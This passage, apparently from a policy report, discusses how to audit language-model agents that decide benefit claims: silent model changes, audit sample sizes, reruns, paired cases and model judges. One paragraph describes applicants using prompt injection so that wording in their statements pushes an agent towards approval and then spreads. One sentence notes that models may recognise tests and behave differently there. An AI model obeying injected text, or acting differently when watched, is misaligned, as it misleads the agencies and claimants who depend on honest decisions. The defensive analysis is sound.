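In April 2026, Simpson and colleagues reran the spacecraft cases with the original prompt. Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 right, or 98.5 percent, up from 89.7 percent about a month earlier. This was a silent model change, in which a model's behaviour changes but its name stays the same and nobody announces a new version.

| Model and test | March 2026 | April 2026 |
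|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74, including the original 58 |

The improvement in Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be due to chance, because at most one of the seven cases that had failed all ten times was still failing. Sonnet 4.6's two-case drop and GPT-5.4's two-case gain could easily be noise.

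A fault in the testing software is harder to rule out, because the researchers have had to correct earlier results. They reported an accuracy of 27 percent for GPT-5.3 on 11 difficult insurance cases, then raised it to 64 percent after discovering that their software had cut off some answers and counted them as errors. They also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 did badly on those cases when it reasoned only briefly. It first scored 7 out of 11, but a more carefully recorded rerun gave 11 out of 11, and none of the saved test programs could reproduce the first result. For the April tests they used a separate replication script that built the same prompts. A change in the model is still the most likely explanation for Opus 4.6, but an agency that saw its own scores jump would have to check its testing software before blaming the vendor.

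A silent change can improve a model and still leave an agency unable to reproduce its earlier decisions. Someone whom Opus 4.6 wrongly refused in March might have qualified in April on the same facts. If she appealed, the agency could rerun her case and get the right answer, but it would have no way to reproduce the refusal. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.3 between the two rounds of tests, so the researchers could not retest it. An agency can archive an old version of a rule engine for as long as appeals last, but it may not be able to keep an old version of a model it rents from a vendor.

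### Newer models and bigger files

By April 2026 the strongest models made almost no errors on these short, tidy problems. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all answered every case in the enlarged insurance test correctly. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance cases, and four model configurations each got 18 to 20 right. These results make it plausible that newer models will soon apply rules as reliably as a rule engine.

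Real case files are much messier, though. In *RuleTrek*, reported in October, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 240 problems in six fields. Each model got a folder of original rule documents and a set of case files, and had up to 30 minutes to search the files and run code. In a tax problem, for instance, it might have to combine a taxpayer's profile, salary records and royalty income, then work out which rules on residency, rates and deductions applied.

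GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest overall score, at 55.3 percent, and the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, at 27 percent. The researchers tested none of Anthropic's models, so the results do not cover every model an agency might buy.

The averages hide large differences between fields. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 85.9 percent on tax, 26.9 percent on procurement and 25.5 percent on PostgreSQL, a database program. All 11 models scored more than twice as high on tax as on procurement. The tax problems were not obviously simpler, since they involved about 12 rules on average, against about nine for procurement, and the rules depended on one another in longer chains. Nested exceptions therefore can't fully explain which problems are difficult for models.

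Looking up the wrong rule explained only some of GPT-6.1-Sol's errors. When Yuan and colleagues gave the model the relevant rules and showed how they were connected, its overall score rose only to 60.4 percent. Its procurement score rose from 26.9 to 43.1 percent, so finding the rules had been a large obstacle there, but the model was still wrong more than half the time.

These results suggest that errors are concentrated in particular kinds of work, though they provide little evidence about whether an individual error would recur on a rerun. An agency that tested an agent on a mixed batch of cases could see a respectable average because of the easy types, then assign the agent a type on which it usually fails. The same weakness would affect the claimants in that group, even if the mistakes in their cases looked different.

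### What gives an agent's errors a common cause

All the cases an agent handles share some parts of the process. When one of those parts is faulty, the same errors occur across cases, as they do with a rule engine, even if the agent's letters and explanations look different.

The prompt is the most obvious common part. Simpson and colleagues give an extreme example from another test, in which GPT-5.4 had to say whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. The prompt included a few worked examples, a standard way to show a model what to do. The model answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases, although only about half the clauses contained such a promise. When the researchers removed the examples and retested 154 of the cases, accuracy rose from 53.9 to 92.9 percent. The examples had apparently pushed the model towards "yes", and an agency that used a similar prompt would make the same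 mistake on almost every case where the right answer was "no".

Some of the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured in their multiple-choice tests came from giving the model different worked examples on each run. An agency using a model for casework would normally give it the same examples for every claim. That removes this source of variance, but if the examples are misleading, they skew the model's answers on every claim.

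Cases also share a model version. When a vendor changes the version, all cases from that day on go through the new one. If the change causes errors, the people affected may live in different places and have quite different claims, with nothing in common except that their cases were decided after the change. An auditor who looks for patterns in claimants' circumstances would miss that connection.

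Forms and documents can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose an agency redesigns its employer form and puts a job's start date where the end date used to be. An agent that mixes up the two will get the length of employment wrong for everyone whose employer used the new form. This danger may be modest, since Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with renamed data fields and changed date formats, but GPT-5.5 kept only about 92 percent of its normal accuracy on the airline tasks after such changes. Simpson and colleagues supplied the facts of each case in labelled fields, so their error rates don't include misread documents. An agent working from scanned letters would make those errors in addition to any errors about the rules.

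Applicants can also create a shared error on purpose. A language model takes in the agency's instructions and the applicant's statement as text, and it can mistake wording in the statement for an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests, so their scores don't show how well agents resist them. Such attacks are dangerous for a public agency because they can spread. If one applicant finds wording that makes the agent more likely to approve a claim, others can copy it from a website or buy it from someone who fills in forms for a fee. Everyone who uses it may be wrongly approved, and none of them has a reason to appeal. Copied wording can also cause errors without bad intent, for example when an advice charity's template letter contains a phrase that the agent misreads.

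Moving to a different model won't necessarily remove a shared error, because models from different vendors sometimes fail on the same case.

Errors that a language-model agent repeats across cases are harder to trace than those of a rule engine, because reviewers can't look up in the code what the affected cases have in common. They have to guess the shared feature, such as the language of a comment, the version of a form or a borrowed phrase, and then test the guess against the cases.

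Tests have produced real examples of the four kinds of error illustrated earlier with invented ones, but the evidence is uneven. It is strongest for errors that are both shared and repeatable. For errors that are isolated and unstable, there is good evidence that they are unstable but little that they are unrelated, because the studies of repeated runs did not test for common features.

| | Repeatable | Unstable |
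|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | In March 2026, Opus 4.6 refused seven qualified applicants in all 70 reruns. Most of those that Simpson and colleagues describe relied on the same exemption. | With the rewritten prompt, Opus 4.6 wrongly approved 20 of 68 applicants in each of two tests, but not exactly the same 20. |
| **Isolated** | In April 2026, Opus 4.6 still failed one of the 68 spacecraft cases, which Simpson and colleagues class as a systematic failure. | On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 5 of 26 requests. Nobody has shown what, if anything, those requests have in common. |

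## Sampled audits and how many cases they must cover

American states audit their unemployment decisions by drawing a random sample every week. According to the Department of Labor's *PIIA 2024 Methodology and Program Description*, each state checks 360 to 480 paid claims a year, plus 150 denials of each of three types: those based on earning too little to qualify, those based on how the job ended, and those made for any other reason. *Workers Denied* (2025), a report from the workers' rights group NELP, quotes the department's aim to "identify system-wide problems, so that when corrected, future errors can be prevented".

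A sample of 150 cases works well for auditing a rule engine's decisions. For a language-model agent, the same sample still gives a rough idea of how often decisions are wrong, but much less information about what to fix.

### What a sample of 150 contains

Suppose a fault spoils a share p of all decisions, and auditors check n of them at random. Each checked decision has a chance of 1 − p of being free of the fault, so the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one example of the fault is therefore:

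1 − (1 − p)^n

If a single fault in a rule engine affects 2 percent of denials, a sample of 150 denials has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98^150) of including at least one affected case. One case is usually enough for a programmer to find the faulty rule.

Now suppose an agent also gets 2 percent of denials wrong, but in 40 unrelated ways, each affecting one denial in 2,000. A sample of 150 is just as likely to contain an error, and on average it contains three. But it has only a 7 percent chance of including any given kind of error. For a 95 percent chance, auditors would have to check about 5,990 denials, which would take 40 years at 150 a year.

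The table shows how much an agency would reduce its errors by fixing every kind of error found in its sample. For comparison, it includes the average state food aid audit, which covers 1,000 cases a year according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*.

| Cases checked | Comparable audit | Chance of including a given kind | Kinds included, out of 40 | Error rate after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
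| 150 | One type of denial, one state, one year | 7% | 3 | 1.9% |
| 480 | Paid claims, larger state, one year | 21% | 9 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | Food aid, average state, one year | 39% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 5,990 | One type of denial, one state, 40 years | 95% | 38 | 0.1% |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes every repair works and breaks nothing else. The rewritten prompt that Simpson and colleagues tried created more errors than it removed.

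But assuming an even split into 40 kinds is pessimistic. If one kind made up half of the agent's errors, a sample of 150 would include at least one error of that kind 78 percent of the time. Real agents do much worse on some kinds of work than others, so an audit will probably find the most common problems and miss many of the rare ones.

Rare errors still matter in a large program, because an error that affects one case in 2,000 reaches 500 people per million decisions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly explains that tests before launch can miss failures because the model will handle far more queries in use than the tests included.

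Agencies could find more of the rare problems by pooling their audits. States together review 50,000 food-aid cases a year, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). If they all used the same agent with the same prompt, each of the 40 kinds would turn up about 25 times. Someone would then have to compare the findings across states and pass them to the people who maintain the agent. That may be difficult because federal rules already limit how closely a state's food-aid auditors can work with its own policy staff, as the National Governors Association notes.

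### Measuring how often an agent is wrong

The same unemployment audit is also meant to estimate how much money states pay out improperly, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) Data*. This kind of estimate works as well for an agent as for a rule engine. Deciding whether an agent's output is right can be harder, but auditors then only need to count the errors, whether or not they have a common cause. Errors that might not recur on a rerun don't distort the count either, provided auditors assess the decision the claimant actually received.

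If auditors find no errors in n cases, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 cases, this limit is about 1 percent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, calculates that auditors need 2,995 cases without an error to get it below 0.1 percent. The size of the program hardly matters, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for a program with a million claims as for one with 20,000.

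Small samples give rough estimates. If auditors find three errors in 150 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be between 0.4 and 5.7 percent. In a program with 100,000 denials a year, that means between 400 and 5,700 people wrongly refused. Finding 20 errors in 1,000 cases would narrow the range to between 1.2 and 3.1 percent. A small sample can be good enough when errors are common. For example, 45 of the Home Office's 203 checked summaries failed, which implies a failure rate of roughly 17 to 28 percent if the specialists chose the summaries at random.

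These formulas also assume that auditors choose the sample size in advance. Auditors who stop checking once the results look good will underestimate the error rate. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* warns about this and about linked cases. Ten claims that one adviser wrote from the same template give auditors less information than ten unrelated claims, because the agent may misread all ten for the same reason.

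Agencies will find little agreed guidance on how many of an agent's decisions to check. Kim (2026) writes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that no method for choosing the number of human reviews is in wide use. Practitioners told Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) that they lacked trusted guidelines for monitoring AI after launch, as described in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. Much of the published advice also has not been tested in live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a research review, found that only nine of its included sources had evaluated their methods this way, and that the evidence was especially thin for generative AI.

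Kim offers a formula for how far a model judge, a language model that scores the output of another model, can reduce the number of human reviews. The judge scores a large number of decisions, and people review a random subset of them. The reduction depends on R², which measures how well the judge's scores predict the human ones, from 0 (not at all, so there is no reduction) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose an agency would normally need 200 human reviews. If R² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 decisions, 65 human reviews give the same precision. Even if the judge scored millions of decisions, the agency would still need at least 200 × (1 − R²), or 60, human reviews.

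The estimate stays valid even if the judge is poor, because people still review a random sample and can correct for the judge's mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that were deliberately biased or tended to make the same mistakes. People labelled between 500 and 1,500 cases, or 5 to 15 percent of the total, and the method remained valid throughout. It also lets auditors check results as they arrive and stop early without invalidating them. An agency shouldn't reuse a judge's measured error rates for a different agent, because *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that those rates can depend on the work being judged. R² could be hard to estimate when errors are rare, since a pilot of 150 cases might contain only three errors.

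An agency can't tell from an agent's error rate alone how much human review the agent needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems at auditing patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. Each model stated how confident it was, and the doubtful cases went to a clinician. To reach 76 percent accuracy overall, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's wrong answers were easier to pick out.

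### From a few errors to a cause

An auditor who finds three wrong decisions by an agent has to guess what each has in common with cases outside the sample. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, examine how large an audit must be to confirm such a guess. They list features that might matter, such as whether a document is long, and compare error rates with and without each feature in part of the sample. They shuffle the labels at random to see how large a difference could arise by chance. If a feature passes that test, they check it again on the rest of the sample.

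This worked when the pattern was very strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about linked tables and got 58 wrong. It failed on 65 percent of the questions that needed three chained lookups to get from a project to its code, but on only 7.5 percent of those that needed one lookup.

The researchers also tried 150 questions from one public reading test and 115 from another, and the model got about half wrong. They confirmed no patterns, although a standard search tool had identified groups of questions with error rates as high as 93 percent. In a separate analysis of one of these tests, a promising difference of 36 percentage points shrank to 5 when they checked it on fresh questions. An auditor who relied on the first result might have spent months on an unnecessary repair.

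Audits of these sizes can also miss real patterns. Repantis and colleagues simulated such audits with one feature that raised the error rate by 5 to 15 percentage points, and their method confirmed it less than 10 percent of the time. The feature had to raise the error rate by 36 to 47 points to have an 80 percent chance of being confirmed. An agency would probably find patterns even harder to confirm, because the simulated model was wrong 40 percent of the time without the feature, which gave the researchers dozens of errors to compare. At a 2 percent error rate, 150 cases would contain about three errors.

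An agency can still diagnose errors if they share an obvious feature. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) reports that, unexpectedly, 242 of 243 answers longer than 1,018 tokens (the word fragments that models process) were wrong. Nearly all of these answers were exactly 1,024 tokens long, so the most likely explanation is that the software had cut them off. An agency should therefore check simple features such as length, date and form version before looking for subtler causes.

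Auditors can also check more cases where errors start to appear. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a test on a system that read clinical notes for 28 kinds of information, such as housing problems and drug use. The system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but between 58 and 100 percent of the time in individual categories. The auditing method needed fewer cases to show that the system fell short because it directed later checks towards categories that seemed weak.

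A sample that concentrates on weak areas will make the agent look worse than it is, unless auditors correct for how likely they were to choose each case. The simplest solution is to keep a random sample for measuring the error rate and investigate suspicious cases separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which engineers read about 100 records of an agent's work closely to learn how it fails, then use a different sample to measure how common the failures are.

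### Running the same case again

Auditors of an agent also need some checks that would be pointless for a rule engine. Agencies already test rule engines with reference cases, a fixed set of cases with agreed answers, but the other checks in the table are new.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same case several times | Unstable errors, whether shared or isolated | Repeatable errors, and slips that are rare on any one case |
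| Run two versions that differ in one irrelevant detail | Shared errors linked to that detail | Errors that affect both versions, or depend on a detail nobody varied |
| Repeat the audit after a change | New errors that noticeably raise the error rate | Rare new errors |
| Run reference cases | Known errors that return | Errors of a kind the set doesn't include |

If an agent approves a claim on one run and refuses it on the next, at least one decision is wrong. Auditors can find these errors by rerunning claims, without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three leading models repeatedly analysed identical sets of simulated financial data. Two runs of the same model reached different conclusions 12, 15 or 20 percent of the time, depending on the model.

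A handful of reruns will reveal most of the claims on which an agent often changes its answer. If it wrongly refuses a claim in one run out of three, five runs will disagree 86 percent of the time. If it does so in one run out of 100, they will disagree only 5 percent of the time. Reruns are useful for these unstable errors because the output may contain no warning. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a model that runs on users' own devices and found that confident errors looked just like correct answers. Only comparing repeated runs helped tell them apart.

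Auditors can compare the steps an agent takes as well as its decisions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that across 1,140 runs, six models usually used the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered. Runs were more likely to fail when the choice of tools was less consistent, while variation in the details seemed harmless. It may not be harmless in casework, where one of those details might be the date range for a wage search.

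Reruns don't help with repeatable errors and may make them look more trustworthy. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that small language models had repeated in all 15 extra runs. They tested how well a method that treats variation between runs as a warning sign separated wrong answers from right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on unstable errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeatable ones. This is expected, since *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, an article on the method, says it targets arbitrary errors, as distinct from consistently wrong answers.

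Reruns may also become less useful as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many repeatable ones. They suggest using a different model as a check. When one model repeated an error, a model from another developer consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. This low overlap is encouraging, but the models were much weaker than current ones and were tested on trivia and school science, so an agency would have to measure the overlap on its own cases.

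### Changing one irrelevant detail

Paired cases can expose some of the shared errors that reruns miss. An auditor takes a real case, changes one detail that should make no difference, and compares how the agent handles the two versions. For example, the auditor could translate a claimant's Spanish comments into English and run the claim again to check whether the agent overlooks the caring exception when claimants write in Spanish.

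Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used this method on records from a London council. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people, produced a male and a female version of each, and had several models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 treated the two versions alike. Google's Gemma gave more attention to men's health problems and described them more directly. In one case it wrote that a man had gone into hospital and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. Its summary of the female version mentioned only a fall and "subsequent health complications".

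An ordinary audit could easily have passed the woman's summary, because nothing in it was false. Rickman checked for invented medical terms and found only 18 in about 1.6 million opportunities across all the models, so the problem was mainly what Gemma left out. Both Gemma and Llama 3 date from 2024, and the study did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. But it shows that an agency can use its own records to look for a bias that can't be seen in any single case.

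The method doesn't suit every case. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, for example, because changing the person's gender would have changed the situation. He also discarded one of three automated measures of tone after finding that it scored identical texts differently for men and women.

Because the agent's errors are unstable, one pair with different outcomes proves little. Auditors need to check whether most of the differences go the same way. Suppose 30 pairs have different outcomes, and the agent refuses the Spanish version in 24 of them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance in only about one in 700 audits.

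### Repeating the audit after each change

An audit covers the model, prompt and tools that the agent was using at the time. If one of them changes, 300 earlier cases without an error no longer show that the current error rate is below 1 percent. Because the model can change without notice, it makes sense to retest agents at intervals, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, even when nothing seems to have changed. Rao and colleagues say that how often to retest is still an open question.

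An audit repeated after a change to an agent must cover many cases to detect a rise in errors. Suppose the change doubles the agent's error rate from 2 to 4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, auditors would need to check about 1,140 decisions from before the change and 1,140 from after it. A state that checks 150 denials of each type a year would probably miss the increase.

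Smaller changes are harder still to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes how Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents repeatedly on the same 500 tasks. They needed about nine runs of the whole set to detect a gain of 2 percentage points in the success rate, and about 36 for a gain of 1 point. An agency that adjusts its prompt every month could not realistically test each version that thoroughly. It would do better to combine its changes into a few updates a year.

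### What reference cases leave out

Reference cases give a quicker warning. An agency can run a few hundred of them every night without human review because it already knows the answers. If the agent has always approved a claim and suddenly refuses it in ten runs out of ten, either the agent or the testing software has changed. Simpson and colleagues noticed the silent change in Claude Opus 4.6 by rerunning their old cases.

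However, people write reference cases about problems they already know. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a language-model agent in everyday use that had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Nearly all of these passed during most of the failures studied, and the most productive way to find failures was to have a person look at the output as a user would. The study deliberately focused on failures that the tests had missed, so it doesn't show how many others the tests caught. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as Rao and colleagues note, and may then behave differently than in real use.

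A fixed set of test cases also becomes less informative as staff adjust the prompt until every case passes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest generating new variants, for example by renaming fields or reordering the data. An agency can also add the errors its random audits find to the set, so that it notices if they come back.

Even a large, up-to-date set of test cases can't replace a random sample of real decisions. An agent that passes 300 randomly chosen cases probably has an error rate below 1 percent, but one that passes 300 cases staff wrote could still get 10 percent of real claims wrong, because those claims may contain problems that nobody thought to include.

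## Deciding whether an agent's output is wrong

An auditor can check a rule engine's decision by recalculating it. If the rule requires at least $5,000 in earnings and the claimant earned $4,000, refusing the claim was correct, and any two auditors who repeat the calculation correctly will agree.

Much of what a language-model agent writes has no single right answer. Two good caseworkers will summarise the same 50-page interview differently, and two different sets of questions might settle the same claim. A refusal with reasons rests partly on a calculation, but an auditor also has to judge whether the reasons address the evidence. Software can still recheck parts of the summaries, questions and refusals.

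| Output | What software can recheck | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an interview | Whether names, dates and sums match the transcript | Whether it leaves out something important |
| Questions for a claimant | Whether the form already answers them | Whether the replies would settle the claim |
| Refusal with reasons | The arithmetic, the deadlines and whether the cited rule exists | Whether the reasons fit the evidence |

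For the rest, agencies rely on people or model judges to compare outputs or score them against a checklist.

### Several reasonable readings of one text

A high accuracy score may cover only the part of a task that is easy to score. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), Najera, Moon and colleagues had four models read 1,260 public comments on a USDA proposal about what food shops must stock to accept food-aid payments. The models matched human labels 91 to 96 percent of the time on whether a comment supported or opposed the proposal. But when they described the main argument in their own words, all four gave the same theme for only 1.4 percent of comments. When they chose from an expert list of 17 categories, all four agreed on 29.9 percent.

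One person also labelled 40 of the comments and, after seeing the models' labels, changed 21 of their own. The researchers had deliberately included comments on which the models disagreed, so a typical batch would probably lead to fewer changes. They argue that many comments can reasonably be read in several ways, and that a single accuracy figure hides this.

What a summary must include is clearer in casework than in public comments. If a claimant quit her job because her mother had a stroke, a summary that omits the stroke is bad, even if the rest is reasonable. Auditors will therefore agree more often if they ask a narrow question, such as whether the summary leaves out a fact that could change the decision.

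Agencies will struggle to find a ready-made test. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues searched more than 1,300 papers for agent tests that use realistic public-sector tasks, follow a whole process, and report both cost and fairness. They found none that met all these criteria. They may have missed a suitable test, because they used a model to classify most of the papers, and in a sample it recognised public-sector tasks less often than people did.

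### The Colorado trial

The Colorado unemployment trial is the most careful attempt to measure this kind of output in a benefits agency. Magesh and colleagues tested their question-drafting tool on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Eight adjudicators alternated weeks with and without the tool. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts.

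Six reviewers from the state's quality assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons. Each time, they read the claim and two questionnaires, without knowing where either questionnaire came from, and chose the better one. Some pairs included the questionnaire Colorado originally sent or the model's unedited draft.

| Comparison | Result | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone against the original questionnaire | 54% preferred the model, 31% the original | 90 |
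| Unaided adjudicators in the trial against the original | 56% preferred the trial draft, 26% the original | 105 |
| Adjudicators with the tool against adjudicators without it | No clear difference | 750 |

The model's lead over the original questionnaires could be due to chance. With only 90 comparisons, a gap that large would arise about one time in ten even if reviewers had no preference. The unaided adjudicators beat the originals by a similar margin, so the weakness of the originals may explain much of the model's lead. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, had no backlog to clear, or taken more care because they were in a trial.

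An agency that compared the model only with its old files would probably have concluded that the tool improved its work. Asking the staff would have given the same impression, because all eight adjudicators called the tool useful and half thought it saved time. But the tool cut average drafting time by only four seconds, which could easily be chance.

The tool may help some staff more than others. Two adjudicators reported that it often pointed them to topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts the two wrote with it. With its help, the two caught up with their colleagues. This would be valuable in an agency with many new recruits, but the evidence comes from only two people.

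### What a ranking leaves out

Magesh and colleagues chose ranking over a scoring sheet because they wanted to know whether the tool made questionnaires better, which is a relative question. Ranking also makes it easier to weigh a questionnaire that is thorough but too long against one that is brief but vague, because reviewers only have to say which they would rather send. The researchers don't have to define a good questionnaire themselves, and they cite earlier work suggesting that ranking can be more reliable than criteria-based ratings when quality depends on values.

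However, an auditor can't get an error rate from a ranking. A reviewer comparing two drafts may prefer the better-worded one even when both omit the question that would settle the claim, and may still pick a winner when both are excellent. A model that wins 54 percent of its comparisons might therefore produce an unusable draft 2 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time.

The result also depends on what the model's drafts are compared with. Reviewers preferred them to the original questionnaires but preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's. If an agency tracked its agent by ranking it against its staff, the agent's score could fall because the staff had improved.

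A simple remedy is to add a yes-or-no question to each comparison, such as "Does this draft leave out anything you need to decide the claim?" On a random sample of drafts, the answers give an error rate that the agency can track monthly. Reviewers would first have to agree on what counts as needed. Even then, the agency would not know whether better questions lead to better decisions. Magesh and colleagues leave that for later work, which could measure how many rounds of questions are needed, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals.

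### A right outcome reached the wrong way

Auditors who check only whether an agent reached the right outcome can miss most of its failures. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in six regulated fields. The agent talked to a simulated customer, looked up records and prepared an action, such as filing a dispute. One check compared the final records with what the customer needed. Another reviewed the conversation and the agent's actions to see whether the agent had followed the required process.

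In government benefits, 118 of 140 runs (84.29 percent) ended with the right outcome, but only 6 (4.29 percent) also passed the process check. Across all six fields, 69.29 percent of runs ended with the right outcome and 13.81 percent also passed the process check. The models ranged from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4, so newer ones may do better.

An agent could fail on process by omitting a notice, taking steps in the wrong order or promising a result it couldn't guarantee. In one banking task, a customer reports an error by phone to a bank that also requires written confirmation. Under a federal regulation, the bank must tell the customer about this requirement and where to send the letter. An agent that files the dispute perfectly but doesn't mention the letter fails. Missing any single requirement, even a minor one, was enough to fail a run.

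Many of these failures might not matter legally. Yu and colleagues say that a process failure in their test is not a finding of legal non-compliance. Some requirements come from regulations and others from an institution's own procedures. In insurance tasks, the agent had to read the policy summary before checking whether the caller had authority to report a claim. No cited regulation prescribes that order, yet agents broke this requirement in 47 of the 466 runs with the right outcome but the wrong process. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the team turned rules into checks. The 4.29 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents obey the law.

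Process failures can still harm claimants. Someone who never receives a proper notice may lose the chance to respond or appeal, as many people in Michigan did. Rule engines can also reach the right outcome through a faulty process, as the defects in the VA's automated grants to veterans' survivors showed. Whether a court would overturn a decision for such a defect usually depends on the law and on whether the defect harmed the claimant.

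The difference also affects how to read official error rates. Magesh and colleagues cite a 44 percent rate of incorrect food-aid denials. The rate comes from a table of "case and procedural error rates", so it may include people whom the state rightly refused but did not properly notify. An agency would learn more by separately counting wrong outcomes, breaches of law and breaches of its own procedures.

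Fixed rules can check some parts of the process, such as whether a notice went out before the decision. In CXBench, such rules caught 137 of the 466 runs that reached the right outcome by the wrong process. Only a model judge flagged the other 329, so most of the main result depends on that judge's accuracy.

### Correcting a judge's bias with a human-scored sample

Yu and colleagues compared the judge with one human expert on 120 runs.

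| | Judge passed the run | Judge failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert passed the run** | 23 | 4 |
| **Expert failed the run** | 10 | 83 |

The judge passed 23 of the 27 good runs, or 85.2 percent, and failed 83 of the 93 bad ones, or 89.2 percent. An agency can use rates like these to correct the judge's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

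share of good outputs = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of outputs that the judge passes, q₁ is the share of good outputs it passes, and q₀ is the share of bad outputs it fails. The formula works because the outputs a judge passes are a mixture of good ones, passed at rate q₁, and bad ones, passed by mistake at rate 1 − q₀. If people have measured both rates, only one share of good outputs fits the observed p.

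Suppose an agency has this judge score 10,000 decisions, and it passes 7,000. The corrected share of good decisions is:

(0.700 + 0.892 − 1) / (0.892 + 0.852 − 1) = 0.592 / 0.744 ≈ 0.80

The uncorrected result suggests that 30 percent of decisions are bad, but the best estimate is about 20 percent.

The judge is too harsh in this example, but it was too lenient in CXBench, where it passed 33 runs and the expert passed 27. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but the share of good outputs differs. As that share rises, the judge has fewer bad outputs to pass by mistake and more good ones to reject by mistake. At these error rates, it switches from too lenient to too harsh when 42 percent of outputs are good. So an agency can't assume that a judge that was lenient in testing will be lenient in use.

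A correction based on so few human scores is also rough. The true share of good decisions could be anywhere from about 69 to 100 percent, according to Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error. The range is this wide mainly because the expert passed only 27 runs, too few to show precisely how often the judge rejects good work. If people scored 100 good and 100 bad decisions and found the same error rates, the range would narrow to between 73 and 89 percent. The judge's real error rates may also be worse than they look, because Yu and colleagues refined the judge on the same 120 runs.

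The correction still works if the share of good decisions changes, as long as the judge's accuracy on good decisions and its accuracy on bad ones both stay the same. It fails if the judge is less accurate on the new cases. For instance, a human-scored sample of English claims may not correct the judge's mistakes on Spanish ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the human-scored cases and the cases in use can bias the result without showing up in the diagnostics it proposes.

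Sometimes an agency would do better to ignore the judge and use the human scores directly. Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected estimate is more precise than those scores, assuming the judge scores very many cases. If half of an agent's outputs are good, the judge must be correct on about 85 percent of both the good and the bad outputs. If 98 percent are good, the requirement rises to more than 98 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the standard, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test. Kim's method for reducing the number of human reviews handles a poor judge better.

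A judge with the error rates in the table would also be poor at identifying individual mistakes. If an agent got 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong, the judge would flag about 180 of them, along with roughly 1,450 correct decisions. Staff would have to reread about nine flagged decisions for each error they found.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Taking a majority vote of several judges helps an agency avoid these mistakes only if the judges make different ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

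The researchers convert this overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

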